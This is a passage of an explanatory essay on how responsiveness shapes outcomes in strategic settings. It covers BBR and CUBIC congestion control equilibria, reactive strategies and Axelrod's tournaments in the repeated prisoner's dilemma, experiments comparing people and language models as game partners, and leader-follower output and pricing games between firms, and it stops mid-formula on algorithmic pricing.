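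Standards documents have recommended congestion control without enforcing it. *Congestion Control Principles* (Floyd, 2000), a statement of best current practice, cites a recommendation to keep designing router mechanisms to deal with unresponsive flows. In 2011, Papadimitriou and colleagues reported that a growing proportion of traffic came from applications without congestion control, including internet calls and video on demand. They repeated the advice that such applications should use some form of it, and listed enforcement among the problems that still needed research.

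### BBR and the mix of algorithms

The line between responsive and unresponsive flows has become less clear since Google introduced the BBR algorithm in 2016. BBR's main rival, CUBIC, is a successor to classic TCP that cuts its window to 70 percent of its size after a loss. BBR instead estimates how fast the narrowest link on its path can deliver its packets, and sends at about that rate. *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?* (Mishra, Tiu and Leong, 2022) reports that BBR spends most of its time in a cycle of eight round trips. It sends at 1.25 times the estimated rate for one round trip to check for more capacity, at 0.75 times for the next to clear any queue, and at the estimated rate for the other six.

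The first version of BBR mostly ignores losses, so it could fail Floyd and Fall's test, in which a router checks whether a flow slows down when its losses rise. If losses rose from 1 to 5 percent, 95 percent of BBR's packets would still arrive, and its estimate of the available bandwidth might hardly change. But BBR does respond to other traffic, by slowing down when that traffic reduces the rate at which its packets get through.

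*BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (2025) lists high losses and unfairness to loss-based algorithms among the known problems of BBR's first version, and says the second is more sensitive to losses. Websites may still want to switch to BBR for its speed, but Mishra and colleagues argue that this advantage shrinks as more of them switch. In their model, the combined share of a link that BBR flows get depends mainly on the size of the router's queue, so each flow gets less as the number of BBR flows grows.

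Suppose ten flows share a link, and the queue can hold twice as much data as the link carries in one round trip. If all the CUBIC flows back off together, the case Mishra and colleagues found closest to their measurements, their equations predict that the BBR flows will get about 63 percent of the link in total.

| BBR flows | Each BBR flow gets | Each CUBIC flow gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 4% |
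| 3 | 21% | 5% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| 6 | 10.4% | 9.3% |
| 7 | 8.9% | 12.5% |

With six BBR flows and four CUBIC flows, no flow would gain by switching. A CUBIC flow that changed to BBR would reduce its share of the bandwidth from 9.3 to 8.9 percent, and a BBR flow that changed to CUBIC would reduce its share from 10.4 to 7.5 percent. This is a Nash equilibrium with both kinds of flow, like the mixed one at the bridge. If the queue were five times as large, the equilibrium would have three BBR flows.

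Experiments in *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* (Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid, 2025) cast doubt on this. These experiments also used ten flows, but with a somewhat smaller queue, and BBR flows got more than their proportional share in every mix. If that is right, every CUBIC flow in that setting would gain by switching to BBR, and the only equilibrium would be all BBR. The title of an experimental study by Srivastava, Fund and Panwar (2023), *Some of the Internet may be Heading Towards BBR Dominance*, suggests that BBR may also come to dominate part of the Internet.

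Scherrer and colleagues explain that the flows' rates often keep swinging, although models like Mishra's assume that they settle down. About every ten seconds, BBR nearly stops sending for 200 milliseconds so that the queue can empty and it can measure the shortest possible round trip. CUBIC keeps sending, so if its window is large at that moment, its packets remain in the queue and BBR's measurement comes out too long, by about 34 percent in one experiment. BBR then keeps more packets in transit, which causes losses and makes CUBIC shrink its window. At a later measurement the queue does empty, BBR corrects its estimate and sends less, and CUBIC grows again. Each algorithm is responding to conditions that the other is about to change. The second and third versions of BBR reduce the swings, but they are somewhat less fair or slower to adapt.

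Adoption so far fits the mixed equilibrium. Mishra (2024), in *Understanding the Modern Internet's Heterogeneous Congestion Control Landscape*, found BBR on 18 percent of the 20,000 most popular websites in 2019 and on a similar share in late 2023. But websites may have kept CUBIC for other reasons, such as not wanting to change software that works. The model also considers only long transfers. Neal Cardwell pointed out this limit and raised the case of short flows, such as web pages, in a reply to Taht (2022) in *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?*, a mailing-list discussion of the paper.

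An algorithm that yields more than its competitors still gets less bandwidth. In *TCP ROCCET* (2025), a cautious algorithm designed for mobile networks always got less than 30 percent of the link's capacity when it competed with the third version of BBR.

### How often competition decides who gets bandwidth

How flows respond to congestion may matter less than it once did. Brown, Kothari and colleagues (2023), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention*, argue that competition between congestion control algorithms (CCAs) rarely decides how much bandwidth a flow gets. Two flows compete only if they share a queue at a link that is too slow for both. Internet providers usually keep traffic on their main links well below capacity and limit each customer to the speed they pay for. Within a household, most flows are too short to compete, and most of the data is video, which needs only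 a limited rate. Even video game streaming uses no more than about 20 to 30 Mbps. Exceptions include large software updates that run at the same time on one home connection.

Providers' limits are a form of the network control that Floyd and Fall called for, but they generally apply to customers rather than individual flows. A customer whose programs ignore losses gets the same limit as one whose programs respond, so the limits give no incentive to slow down. Congestion collapse also remains possible when algorithms compete less. Brown and colleagues note that many short flows can overload a link without their algorithms interacting.

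Brown and colleagues call their claim a hypothesis, and their data support it only weakly. They examined almost 10,000 internet speed tests from June 2023 and discarded more than half because the records were too short. Of the remaining 4,133, all but 35 appeared to use mobile connections or were limited at times by the sending program or the receiver. However, a recording of a flow that kept a steady speed can't show what would have happened if the sender had tried to use more bandwidth.

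One proposal is to identify unresponsive traffic with a method from *Elasticity Detection* (2018). A sender speeds up and slows down in small pulses and checks whether the other traffic on its path reacts. In a trial on an emulated 48 Mbps link, classic TCP and BBR reacted clearly more than a video stream, a series of short flows or a constant-rate flow. The method recognises BBR as responsive because the pulses change the available bandwidth instead of the loss rate. *Elasticity Detection* reports an accuracy of at least 85 percent under a range of conditions. However, small pulses can miss flows that respond slowly, and pulses large enough to catch them could cause congestion.

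## The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet again and again, and each sees exactly what the other did last time, so each can respond in kind. A sender on a crowded internet link can't do this because it can't tell whose packets displaced its own.

Suppose that in each round Ana and Ben each decide, at the same time, whether to do the other a favour. A favour lowers the giver's payoff by c = 1 and raises the receiver's by b = 3. Doing the favour is cooperating, and withholding it is defecting.

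| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | 2 each | Ana −1, Ben 3 |
| **Ana defects** | Ana 3, Ben −1 | 0 each |

Ana saves 1 by defecting in a given round, whatever Ben does, and the same is true for him. If they meet only once, both defect and get nothing, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Repetition helps only if at least one of them responds to what the other does. If Ben's strategy is unresponsive, Ana should defect in every round, however many there are.

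### How responsive a partner has to be

The simplest responsive strategies, called reactive strategies, depend only on the other player's last move. A player using one cooperates with probability p if the other just cooperated and with probability q if the other just defected. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) calls the difference r = p − q the degree of reciprocity. It is the player's response slope, or how much their action changes when the other's changes by one unit. Biologists measure a similar slope when they study how bird parents adjust their feeding to each other's.

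| Strategy | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Generous tit for tat (forgives one defection in three) | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Generous tit for tat does the same but sometimes cooperates after a defection.

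Suppose Ben plays a reactive strategy. If Ana always cooperates, he cooperates with probability p, and she gets bp − c per round. If she always defects, he cooperates with probability q, and she gets bq. The difference is

(bp − c) − bq = br − c.

So steady cooperation is better for Ana when br is greater than c, which here means r is above 1/3. Her best choice depends on how much Ben's behaviour responds to hers, not on how friendly he is. If he cooperates 80 percent of the time after she cooperates and 60 percent of the time after she defects, r is only 0.2. Ana then gets 1.4 by cooperating and 1.8 by defecting, so his leniency gives her a reason to defect.

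Ana can't do better by mixing the two. If she cooperates in a share x of rounds, Ben cooperates in a share q + rx, and she gets

b(q + rx) − cx = bq + (br − c)x.

Her payoff rises steadily with x if br is greater than c and falls steadily if br is less than c, so the best x is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. If br = c, every x gives her the same payoff.

The condition assumes a very long game. If the game continues after each round only with probability δ, a favour can be returned only if there is a next round, so the condition becomes δbr > c. Even against tit for tat, δ must then be above 1/3. If both players know that a round is the last, neither has any reason to cooperate in it.

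A responsive player can also use the condition to claim more than an equal share. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025) studies strategies that fix a relationship between the two players' payoffs whatever the other player does, an idea that goes back to Press and Dyson. Suppose Ana returns Ben's cooperation five times in seven and always defects after he defects. Then p = r = 5/7, and she cooperates 5/7 as often as he does. If he cooperates in a share y of rounds, she gets 3y − (5/7)y = (16/7)y and he gets (15/7)y − y = (8/7)y, half as much. Since r is above 1/3, Ben still does best by cooperating every time, which gives him about 1.14 per round and Ana about 2.29.

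This works only if Ana sticks to her rule and Ben adapts to it. If both use the rule, every lapse leads to more defection until neither cooperates, and both get nothing. The textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* notes that such extortionate strategies tend not to survive in models of evolution.

### What mistakes do to tit for tat

When both players are reactive, each one's cooperation rate depends on the other's. Writing x for the long-run rates, with A for Ana and B for Ben,

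x_A = q_A + r_A x_B and x_B = q_B + r_B x_A.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

x_A = (q_A + r_A q_B) / (1 − r_A r_B).

*Direct Reciprocity* gives an example with two players, here called Ana and Ben. Ana has p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, Ben has p = 0.7 and q = 0.1, and r is 0.6 for both. Ana cooperates in 0.36/0.64 of rounds, or 56 percent, and Ben cooperates in 44 percent. If a favour costs the giver 1 and brings the recipient 3, Ana gets 0.75 per round and Ben gets 1.25. Ben would get 1.7 if he always cooperated, so a player can do better than his partner without doing as well as he could.

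Now suppose both play tit for tat, but each does the opposite of what they intended with a small probability e. If Ana defects by mistake, Ben defects in the next round while she cooperates. Then she defects and he cooperates, and they go on taking turns until another mistake, which may restore cooperation or leave both defecting. With mistakes, p is 1 − e and q is e, so r is 1 − 2e. For two identical players the formula reduces to q/(1 − r), which gives

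e / 2e = 1/2.

When two tit-for-tat players sometimes make mistakes, they cooperate only half the time in the long run, however rare the mistakes are. Rarer mistakes only make cooperation decline more slowly. Each player's average payoff falls from 2 to 1 per round.

Forgiveness repairs most of the damage caused by mistakes, as the table shows for players who make them in 1 percent of rounds. The last column gives the payoff to a partner who always defects. A partner who always cooperates gets 1.97 in every row.

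| Chance of forgiving a defection | Cooperation between two of the same kind | Steady defector gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit for tat) | 50% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 91.5% | 0.32 |
| 1/3 | 97.1% | 1.01 |
| 2/3 | 98.5% | 1.99 |
| 100% (always cooperate) | 99% | 2.97 |

A little forgiveness achieves most of the gain, but defection becomes profitable once forgiveness exceeds a limit close to 2/3, where r falls to c/b.

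### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit for tat became famous through two computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. People submitted programs, and each program played every other program, a copy of itself and one that chose at random. The first tournament had 14 entries and the second had 63. Tit for tat, which the psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted, won both.

Tit for tat won Axelrod's tournaments without ever outscoring the player it faced. It defects only after the other player has, so it can't defect more often than they do. It won because so many of its matches consisted mostly of mutual cooperation. Axelrod attributed its success to being nice (never the first to defect), ready to retaliate, forgiving, not envious and simple.

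The code for the first tournament is lost, but the entries for the second survive. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Repetition matters because some entries make random choices, and Axelrod had run only five games for each pair. Tit for tat won 63 percent of the reruns. Otto Borufsen's entry, which came third in the original, won 31 percent. It plays much like tit for tat but has ways to escape runs of mutual or alternating defection. Every 25 moves, it checks whether the opponent seems random or very uncooperative, and if so it starts to defect.

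Tit for tat's win is therefore fairly robust for that set of entries, and adding a few more usually doesn't change it. When Knight and colleagues added one of 209 newer strategies to the tournament, tit for tat won about 85 percent of the time. When they added four, it won 75 percent of the time.

The other entries in the second tournament suited tit for tat. Players cooperated in 75 percent of moves, partly because the entrants knew how the first tournament had ended and many had designed programs to work well with tit for tat. When Knight and colleagues introduced errors into 1 percent of moves, cooperation fell to 65 percent and tit for tat lost its lead, finishing behind Borufsen's program, which came tenth. This test is a little unfair, because the entrants might have made their programs more forgiving if they had expected errors. In an error-free tournament of 272 strategies, eleven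 of the top sixteen were programs that researchers had trained by computer search. Borufsen's program came sixteenth, the best result among the original entries.

The tournaments showed that a simple responsive strategy can do very well among players who mostly cooperate and are responsive themselves. They did not show that it is the best strategy in general. No strategy could be, because the best reply to a player who always defects is to defect too. *Direct Reciprocity* cites Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), who studied 45,600 tournaments and found that Axelrod's advice doesn't hold across different fields of players. Some envy can help, and so can matching how cooperative the other players are.

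### When everyone is learning

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 players who, unlike entries in a tournament, adjust their strategies. Each starts with a random p and q. At every step, all the players play each other, and then each shifts p and q in the direction that would raise their own payoff fastest. A player's learning rate determines how far they shift. In these simulations, a favour gives the recipient twice what the giver loses, so cooperating raises a player's payoff only against partners whose r is above 1/2.

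If all the players learn at the same rate, they all end up defecting. If their rates vary around that same average, they end up close to generous tit for tat and get almost the highest possible payoff.

In both populations, p and q start out random, so only one player in eight has an r above 1/2, and almost everyone gains by cooperating less. Forgiveness disappears first, until players cooperate after a defection only by mistake. The outcome then depends on how many players still return cooperation. If everyone has learned at the same rate, too few do, and the remaining cooperation disappears too. If rates vary, some slow learners haven't yet lost their high p. They make cooperation profitable for the others, who become more reciprocal, which makes cooperation even more profitable. Forgiveness then returns and settles at the level where r equals c/b, because any more would make defection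 profitable.

To check this explanation, Wolfe and Plotkin switched the learning rates once forgiveness had disappeared. Players switched from varied rates to a low uniform rate still reached generous tit for tat, while players switched from a uniform rate to varied ones still ended up defecting. So the variation matters because of what it preserves early on. A slow learner has roughly the same effect on the population as a player committed to a response rule, though without intending to.

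If favours are worth too little compared with their cost, no amount of variation in learning rates produces cooperation, and in groups of ten players the outcome often depends on chance. A small amount of random noise in the learning process had a similar effect to varied learning rates on a population that learned at a uniform rate, but not on an isolated pair.

### A few players who never adapt

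Slow learners help the others in that model, but committed players can also undermine cooperation. Heller and Mohlin's *Observations on Cooperation* (2018) considers a large population in which people meet a new partner each time and see a few of that partner's past actions towards others. If Ben defects against Ana, she can't punish him herself because she won't meet him again, but his next partner may see what he did.

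Earlier theories explained how cooperation could last among strangers if everyone was rational. In one of them, people cooperate until someone defects against them and then defect against everyone they meet, so one defection spreads through the whole population. This threat deters rational players, but a single person who always defects would set it off. Heller and Mohlin add a small share of players who follow fixed strategies, whether or not they benefit from them. They find that cooperation's survival depends on whether defecting gains more against a cooperator or against a defector.

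In Axelrod's tournaments, defecting gained a player 2 points against a cooperator (5 instead of 3) and 1 point against a defector (1 instead of 0). Heller and Mohlin prove that always defecting is the only equilibrium that survives in games like this, where defecting gains more against a cooperator. Because the committed players behave differently from the rest, a partner with defections on their record is more likely to defect again. Defecting against that partner therefore gains less than defecting against someone with a clean record. This gives undecided players more reason to cooperate with people who have bad records, which rewards those who always defect.

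When defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator, cooperation can last as long as people see at least two of a partner's past actions. Everyone cooperates with a partner who has no observed defections and defects against one with two or more, and some also defect after seeing just one. In the game of favours, defecting saves 1 whether the partner cooperates or defects, so the game is exactly on the borderline between the two kinds of game, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

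These equilibria are unique under the assumption that people respond only to their partner's record, not to their own past or the date. Without this assumption, Heller and Mohlin show only that full cooperation is impossible in the first kind of game. The problem is much less serious for people who keep the same partner. A tit-for-tat player paired with a committed defector loses 1 in the first round and nothing after that, and no other pair is affected.

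### Why no learner can handle every partner

Ana could choose her best reply if she knew Ben's strategy, but learning it may lower her payoff by more than the knowledge raises it. Suppose he either always cooperates or plays grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever. If he always cooperates, she should always defect and get 3 per round. If he plays grim trigger, she should always cooperate and get 2 per round. She can't tell the two strategies apart until she defects, and defecting against grim trigger gets her 3 once and then at most 0 per round, so no way of playing is best against both.

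Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, start from a similar example and ask whether the problem goes away if the partner always forgives. They assume that each action has a fixed long-run value, which Ana will get if she sticks to that action for long enough, whatever she did before. They prove that even then, for any learning method, there is some partner against whom it does worse than the best single action would have.

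The proof uses a coordination game instead of a prisoner's dilemma. Ana and Ben each choose one of N actions, with N at least 3, and Ana gets 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. If her method eventually settles on one action, Ben can choose at random until she has probably settled. From then on, he rewards only the action she was least likely to settle on, by playing it whenever she played it in the previous round. She rarely discovers this, so with ten actions she averages about 0.2 at most, when the right action would have brought her 1.

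If her method never stops experimenting, Ben can choose at random until she has probably moved on to another action, and match her only if she keeps to the same action for longer than that. Any action would bring her 1 per round if she kept to it, but she almost never does so for long enough to find this out. Ben can combine the two strategies against a method that sometimes settles and sometimes doesn't.

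This worst case is extreme because Ben's strategy depends on complete knowledge of how Ana learns. In practice, partners with some knowledge of a learner's method can exploit it, as firms can with a rival's pricing software, but few would go this far to make cooperation fail. For methods that only sometimes settle, Ben's strategy may even be impossible for a computer to carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some practical method could learn to deal with every partner that a computer could simulate. They suggest assuming that partners adapt only in ways that make sense given their own beliefs, which would rule out Ben's strategy.

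### Estimating strategies from people's choices

Researchers can see people's choices but not their strategies, so they usually use a method called strategy frequency estimation. They list some candidate strategies and assume that each person follows one of them but makes occasional mistakes. They then find the share of people following each strategy, and the rate of mistakes, that make everyone's choices most probable.

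Suppose a player and their partner play five rounds. The partner defects only in the second round, and the player defects only in the third. If people make mistakes 10 percent of the time, the probability of the player's five choices under a given strategy is found by multiplying together 0.9 for each choice that matches what the strategy prescribes and 0.1 for each that doesn't.

| Candidate | Its five moves | Matches | Probability |
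|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | C C D C C | 5 | 0.59 |
| Always cooperate | C C C C C | 4 | 0.066 |
| Grim trigger | C C D D D | 3 | 0.007 |
| Always defect | D D D D D | 1 | 0.0001 |

Tit for tat explains the choices nine times as well as the next candidate. But if the partner had always cooperated, the first three candidates would have made the same moves, and the method could not have told them apart.

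In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) applied this method to 234 people who played either another person or the language model GPT-5.2. After each round, there was an 80 percent chance of another. People who played GPT-5.2 without being able to chat with it cooperated in 49 percent of rounds. About 40 percent of them always defected, and grim trigger was the other main strategy. A single chat before the game raised cooperation to 84 percent, and almost nobody always defected.

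When people could chat before every round, an estimated 15 percent of those playing against another person always cooperated, and about 85 percent used responsive strategies, most often tit for tat. Of those playing against GPT-5.2, an estimated 40 percent always cooperated and about 60 percent used responsive strategies, none of them tit for tat. Anwar and Georgalos caution that partners defected too rarely for the method to separate these strategies clearly.

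### Asking people, and programming their partners

A more direct method is to ask people for their whole strategy. They can choose one from a list, or give an opening move and a response to each of the four possible results of the previous round. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy choice in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, had people design strategies that then played in their place. Tit for tat and grim trigger were among the strategies people chose. Although theorists had thought highly of win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one, few people chose it.

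Because these strategies determine the players' earnings, people have a reason to answer carefully. Mere announcements are less reliable. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, people almost always kept promises to cooperate but carried out threats to punish a partner's defection only about half the time.

Experimenters can also program the partner and see how people respond. Pool and Grofman, in *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, had 41 young people in West Germany play three games of 100 rounds each against a computer. In each game, the computer copied the person's last move with a fixed probability, either 7/8 or 5/8, and otherwise did the opposite, so r was either 3/4 or 1/4. The payoffs were as if cooperating cost a player 3 pfennigs and gave the other 8, so steady cooperation earned more than steady defection if r was above 3/8. When r was 3/4,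 steady cooperation earned 4 pfennigs a round on average and steady defection 1. When r was 1/4, cooperation earned 2 and defection 3.

People cooperated more when the computer was more responsive, as the condition predicts. Leaving out the first and last rounds, they cooperated in 49 percent of rounds when r was 3/4 and in 30 percent when it was 1/4. Of the 41 people, 35 cooperated more with the more responsive computer. When the computer became more or less responsive between the first game and the second, most people changed how often they cooperated in the same direction. But they were far from the best reply, which is to cooperate always or never. Even when cooperating would have earned four times as much, they defected about half the time.

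Pool and Grofman gave some players a hint that the computer might be responding to them. The hint was meant to help them find the best reply, but it increased cooperation against both computers. Cooperation rose from 25 to 37 percent against the less responsive one, where cooperating lost money. The hint seems to have encouraged people to cooperate without making them check whether the computer responded enough to make cooperation profitable. The players may also have cared about something other than money, although their partner was a machine. *Facing the Grim Truth*, a more recent experiment with robot partners, starts from the opposite puzzle, that many people always defect even when the game is likely to last long enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium.

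Researchers now test language models in the same ways. Anwar and Georgalos found that tit for tat described GPT-5.2 best in every version of their experiment. The model opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first, but once a person had defected, it punished for longer than people did. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested five small open models and found that most cooperated more than people do. When partners changed between rounds, people cooperated 28.5 percent of the time, while several of the models exceeded 80 percent. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tests models from different companies against the same 13 fixed strategies, including tit for tat, grim trigger, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection.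 It reports that how much models cooperate varies between companies and between generations of model.

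## Competing firms and the gain from moving first

Competing firms face a similar dilemma. Two firms that sell the same product would both earn more if both produced less, because the price would be higher, but each can gain by producing a little more itself. Unlike a player who must either cooperate or defect, a firm can change its output by small amounts. A firm that refuses to adjust its output can also gain when its rival adjusts.

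### Two firms choosing how much to produce

Suppose Ana and Ben each own a firm and decide how much to produce in each round. The price is 109 minus their total output, and each unit costs 1 to make. *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment with these numbers in which people competed with computer programs.

If Ana produces a and Ben produces b, her profit is

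a(108 − a − b).

The two factors, a and 108 − a − b, add up to 108 − b whatever she chooses. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so her best reply is

a = (108 − b)/2.

Her response slope is −1/2, so she makes half a unit less for every extra unit Ben makes. His best reply to her has the same form. If they choose at the same time, the only Nash equilibrium is 36 units each. The price is then 37, and each earns 36 × 36 = 1,296. Economists call this the Cournot model, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who published it in 1838.

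The Stackelberg model is a leader-follower game, in which one firm fixes its output before the other chooses. If Ben leads and Ana gives her best reply, his profit is

b(108 − b − (108 − b)/2) = b(108 − b)/2.

This is largest when b is 54. Ana then produces 27.

| | Ben's output | Ana's output | Price | Ben's profit | Ana's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They choose at the same time | 36 | 36 | 37 | 1,296 | 1,296 |
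| Ben leads and Ana follows | 54 | 27 | 28 | 1,458 | 729 |
| Both insist on the leader's output | 54 | 54 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| They agree to share the market | 27 | 27 | 55 | 1,458 | 1,458 |

Ben gains because Ana produces less when he produces more. When both produce 36, an extra unit would bring him about 36 but also lower the price by 1 on the 36 units he already sells, so he gains nothing. If Ana responds by producing half a unit less, the price falls by only 0.5, and he gains about 18. If she had kept producing 36 whatever he did, producing 54 would have earned him only 972.

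He also has to be unable to change his mind. Once Ana has settled on 27, his best reply is to cut back to 40 or 41 units, which would earn him 1,640. If she expected this, she would produce more than 27 in the first place. And if both firms commit to 54, neither makes any profit, just as two drivers who never yield both lose at the bridge.

### When the follower can't quite see the leader's move

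The follower also has to know what the leader has done, just as a driver in the game of Chicken has to see that the other driver has thrown away the steering wheel. Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slightly unreliable observation can eliminate the advantage of moving first.

Suppose Ana receives a report of Ben's output that is almost always right, but any output can occasionally produce any report. If she is certain that he plans to make 54 units and the report shows 40, she will conclude that the report is wrong and still produce 27. Ben could then actually make 40 units without changing her output, and earn 1,640 instead of 1,458, so 54 and 27 can't be an equilibrium. However rare the errors are, the same reasoning rules out every pair of outputs in which Ben's isn't the best reply to Ana's, which leaves only 36 each.

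This argument relies on Ana being certain of Ben's plan. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) point out in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium in which players choose partly at random. The follower then learns something new from the report, so she has a reason to respond to it. When errors are rare, the outcome is close to the one with perfect observation. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* compared four versions of a similar game in an experiment, with reports of varying quality, and experienced players did not behave as Bagwell predicted. Small errors therefore seem less damaging to a leader in practice than the original result suggests. But if nobody can observe the leader's output, the leader is in effect choosing at the same time as the follower.

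### When firms set prices

Outputs in this example are strategic substitutes, meaning that when one firm produces more, the other's best reply is to produce less. Actions are strategic complements if the best reply to a rival doing more is to do more as well. The economists Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer introduced these terms in 1985. Prices are usually complements, because a firm can charge more when its rival does.

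Suppose Ana and Ben now sell similar but not identical products that cost nothing to make. Each sells 168 minus twice their own price plus the other's price, in units. Ana's best reply to Ben's price p is (168 + p)/4, so her response slope is +1/4.

| | Ben's price | Ana's price | Ben's profit | Ana's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They choose at the same time | 56 | 56 | 6,272 | 6,272 |
| Ben leads and Ana follows | 60 | 57 | 6,300 | 6,498 |

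When Ben sets his price first, he raises it because he knows that Ana will raise hers too. Both gain, but she gains about eight times as much, because she also undercuts him and takes some of his customers. Each would therefore prefer the other to commit first. If their products were identical, leading would be even worse, because the follower could take every customer by charging slightly less.

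Whether a firm should commit or keep its freedom to respond therefore depends on what it is choosing. In both examples, the leader earns more than it would if both firms chose at the same time, but the follower earns less when they choose outputs and more when they choose prices.

### People against five computer rules

More than 600 people took part in Dürsch and colleagues' experiment. Each played 40 rounds of the output game against a program. They knew that it followed a fixed rule but not which one. Most played over the internet, with a place on a high-score list as their only reward, and 50 played in a laboratory for money. There were five rules:

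- **Best reply:** produce the best reply to the person's last output.
- **Fictitious play:** produce the best reply to the whole record of the person's past outputs.
- **Trial and error:** change output by 4 units each round, continuing in the same direction if profit rose and turning back if it fell.
- **Reinforcement:** choose at random, favouring outputs close to those that have earned the most so far.
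- **Imitation:** repeat whichever output, its own or the person's, earned more in the last round.

People could have worked out the next move of every rule except reinforcement, so Dürsch and colleagues added some randomness to the other rules. The table gives average outputs for people who played over the internet and could see all past rounds. The last column describes the profits of first-time players in all versions of the experiment.

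| Program | People's output | Program's output | First-time players' profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply | 52 | 28 | Slightly below 1,296 |
| Fictitious play | 46 | 32 | Slightly below 1,296 |
| Trial and error | 49 | 32 | Slightly below 1,296 |
| Reinforcement | 47 | 36 | Clearly lower, but with the widest range |
| Imitation | 46 | 48 | Less than half of that against the first three |

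Against the best-reply program, people produced close to the leader's 54 units on average, and the program produced close to the follower's 27. Profits generally rose when people played again, and those who returned to face best reply or fictitious play averaged more than 1,296. Dürsch and colleagues counted someone as acting like a leader if they produced at least 50 units in at least 36 of the 40 rounds. Against best reply, 19 percent of first-time players and 32 percent of repeat players did this. The most successful person against this program produced 55 units in every round.

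One person found something better than constant leadership, a cycle of 108, 70, 54 and 42 units. Leaving out the program's random variation, the cycle works like this:

| Person's output | Program's output | Person's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 |

The person floods the market in the first round, at a small loss, and the program responds by producing nothing in the second. The person could then earn 2,916 by producing 54 units, but produces 70 to keep the program's output lower in the third round. The average profit is 1,520 per round, compared with 1,458 for a constant leader. The best possible cycle, 108, 68, 54 and 41, earns only 2 more. Although the person's output changes every round, the cycle is unresponsive because it follows a fixed schedule regardless of what the program does.

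Dürsch and colleagues also simulated a player who always knew exactly what the program was about to produce and gave the best reply. Repeat players earned more than this simulated player against the best-reply, trial-and-error and reinforcement programs. The simulated player ignored how its own output affected the program's later moves, and in a long game that effect can be worth more than knowing the next move.

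Fictitious play took more patience to exploit. If an opponent has produced 36 units for ten rounds and then produces 54, their average rises only to about 37.6, so the program cuts its output by less than 1 unit, whereas the best-reply program would cut by 9. Fictitious play earned the most of the five programs, settling at more than 1,000 per round.

Results against the reinforcement program depended heavily on luck. Nine of the ten highest scores came from games against it, mostly because it happened to get stuck at a low output. The top scorer, who earned an average of 2,117, faced a program that produced only about 10 units per round.

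Imitation was the only program that earned more than the people who played against it, and nobody could beat it by more than a small margin. Both firms sell at the same price, so whichever produces more earns more, as long as the price is above cost. If a person produces 54 units to push the program into the follower's role, the program copies that output because it earned more than its own, and then neither firm makes a profit. Copying protects the imitator from exploitation, but it is expensive, because both sides' profits fell over the 40 rounds.

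People in these games may have been more aggressive than real managers would be. Average output was about 49 units on the internet and 42 in the laboratory, where pay depended on profit. When Dürsch and colleagues paid another laboratory group a fixed fee, its average was 48, so the difference seems to come from the payment scheme rather than the setting. But even the people paid by profit produced well over 36 units.

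### When both firms are people

People produced less when they played against each other than against computers. In a similar experiment by Huck, Normann and Oechssler in 2004, pairs of people produced about 9 percent less than the equilibrium output. Against computers, people produced 33 percent more than the equilibrium, or 17 percent more in the laboratory. The experiments differed slightly in demand and number of rounds, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Dürsch and colleagues suggest that people may care about fairness towards another person, expect retaliation, or think that a person is harder to fool than a program.

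*Stackelberg beats Cournot*, by Huck, Müller and Normann, compared those games, in which the two firms chose at the same time, with games in which one firm chose first. As the theory predicts, total output was higher when one firm led, whether people kept the same partner or changed partners. But when leaders tried to exploit their position, followers often punished them by producing more than the best reply. Given how followers behaved, leaders would have earned much more by producing less than the theory predicts.

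A follower can punish a leader while losing fairly little herself. In the example above, if Ben produces 54 and Ana answers with 36 instead of 27, her profit falls by 81 and his by 486. A follower who dislikes earning half as much as the leader may accept that loss. If she will meet the same leader again, she may also gain a reputation that makes him produce less next time. The best-reply program never punishes a leader, which is why people could lead it so easily.

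### How a seller that ignores its rival can keep prices high

Many sellers now let software set their prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) study what happens when one of two sellers uses a learning algorithm and the other ignores its rival's prices.

The algorithm belongs to a class that researchers call no-regret. Regret compares what an algorithm earned with what the best single price would have earned if the rival's prices had been the same. If u_t(x) is what price x would have earned in round t, and x_t is the price the algorithm actually charged, the average regret over T rounds is

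[max_x Σ u_t(x) − Σ u_t(x_t)] / T.

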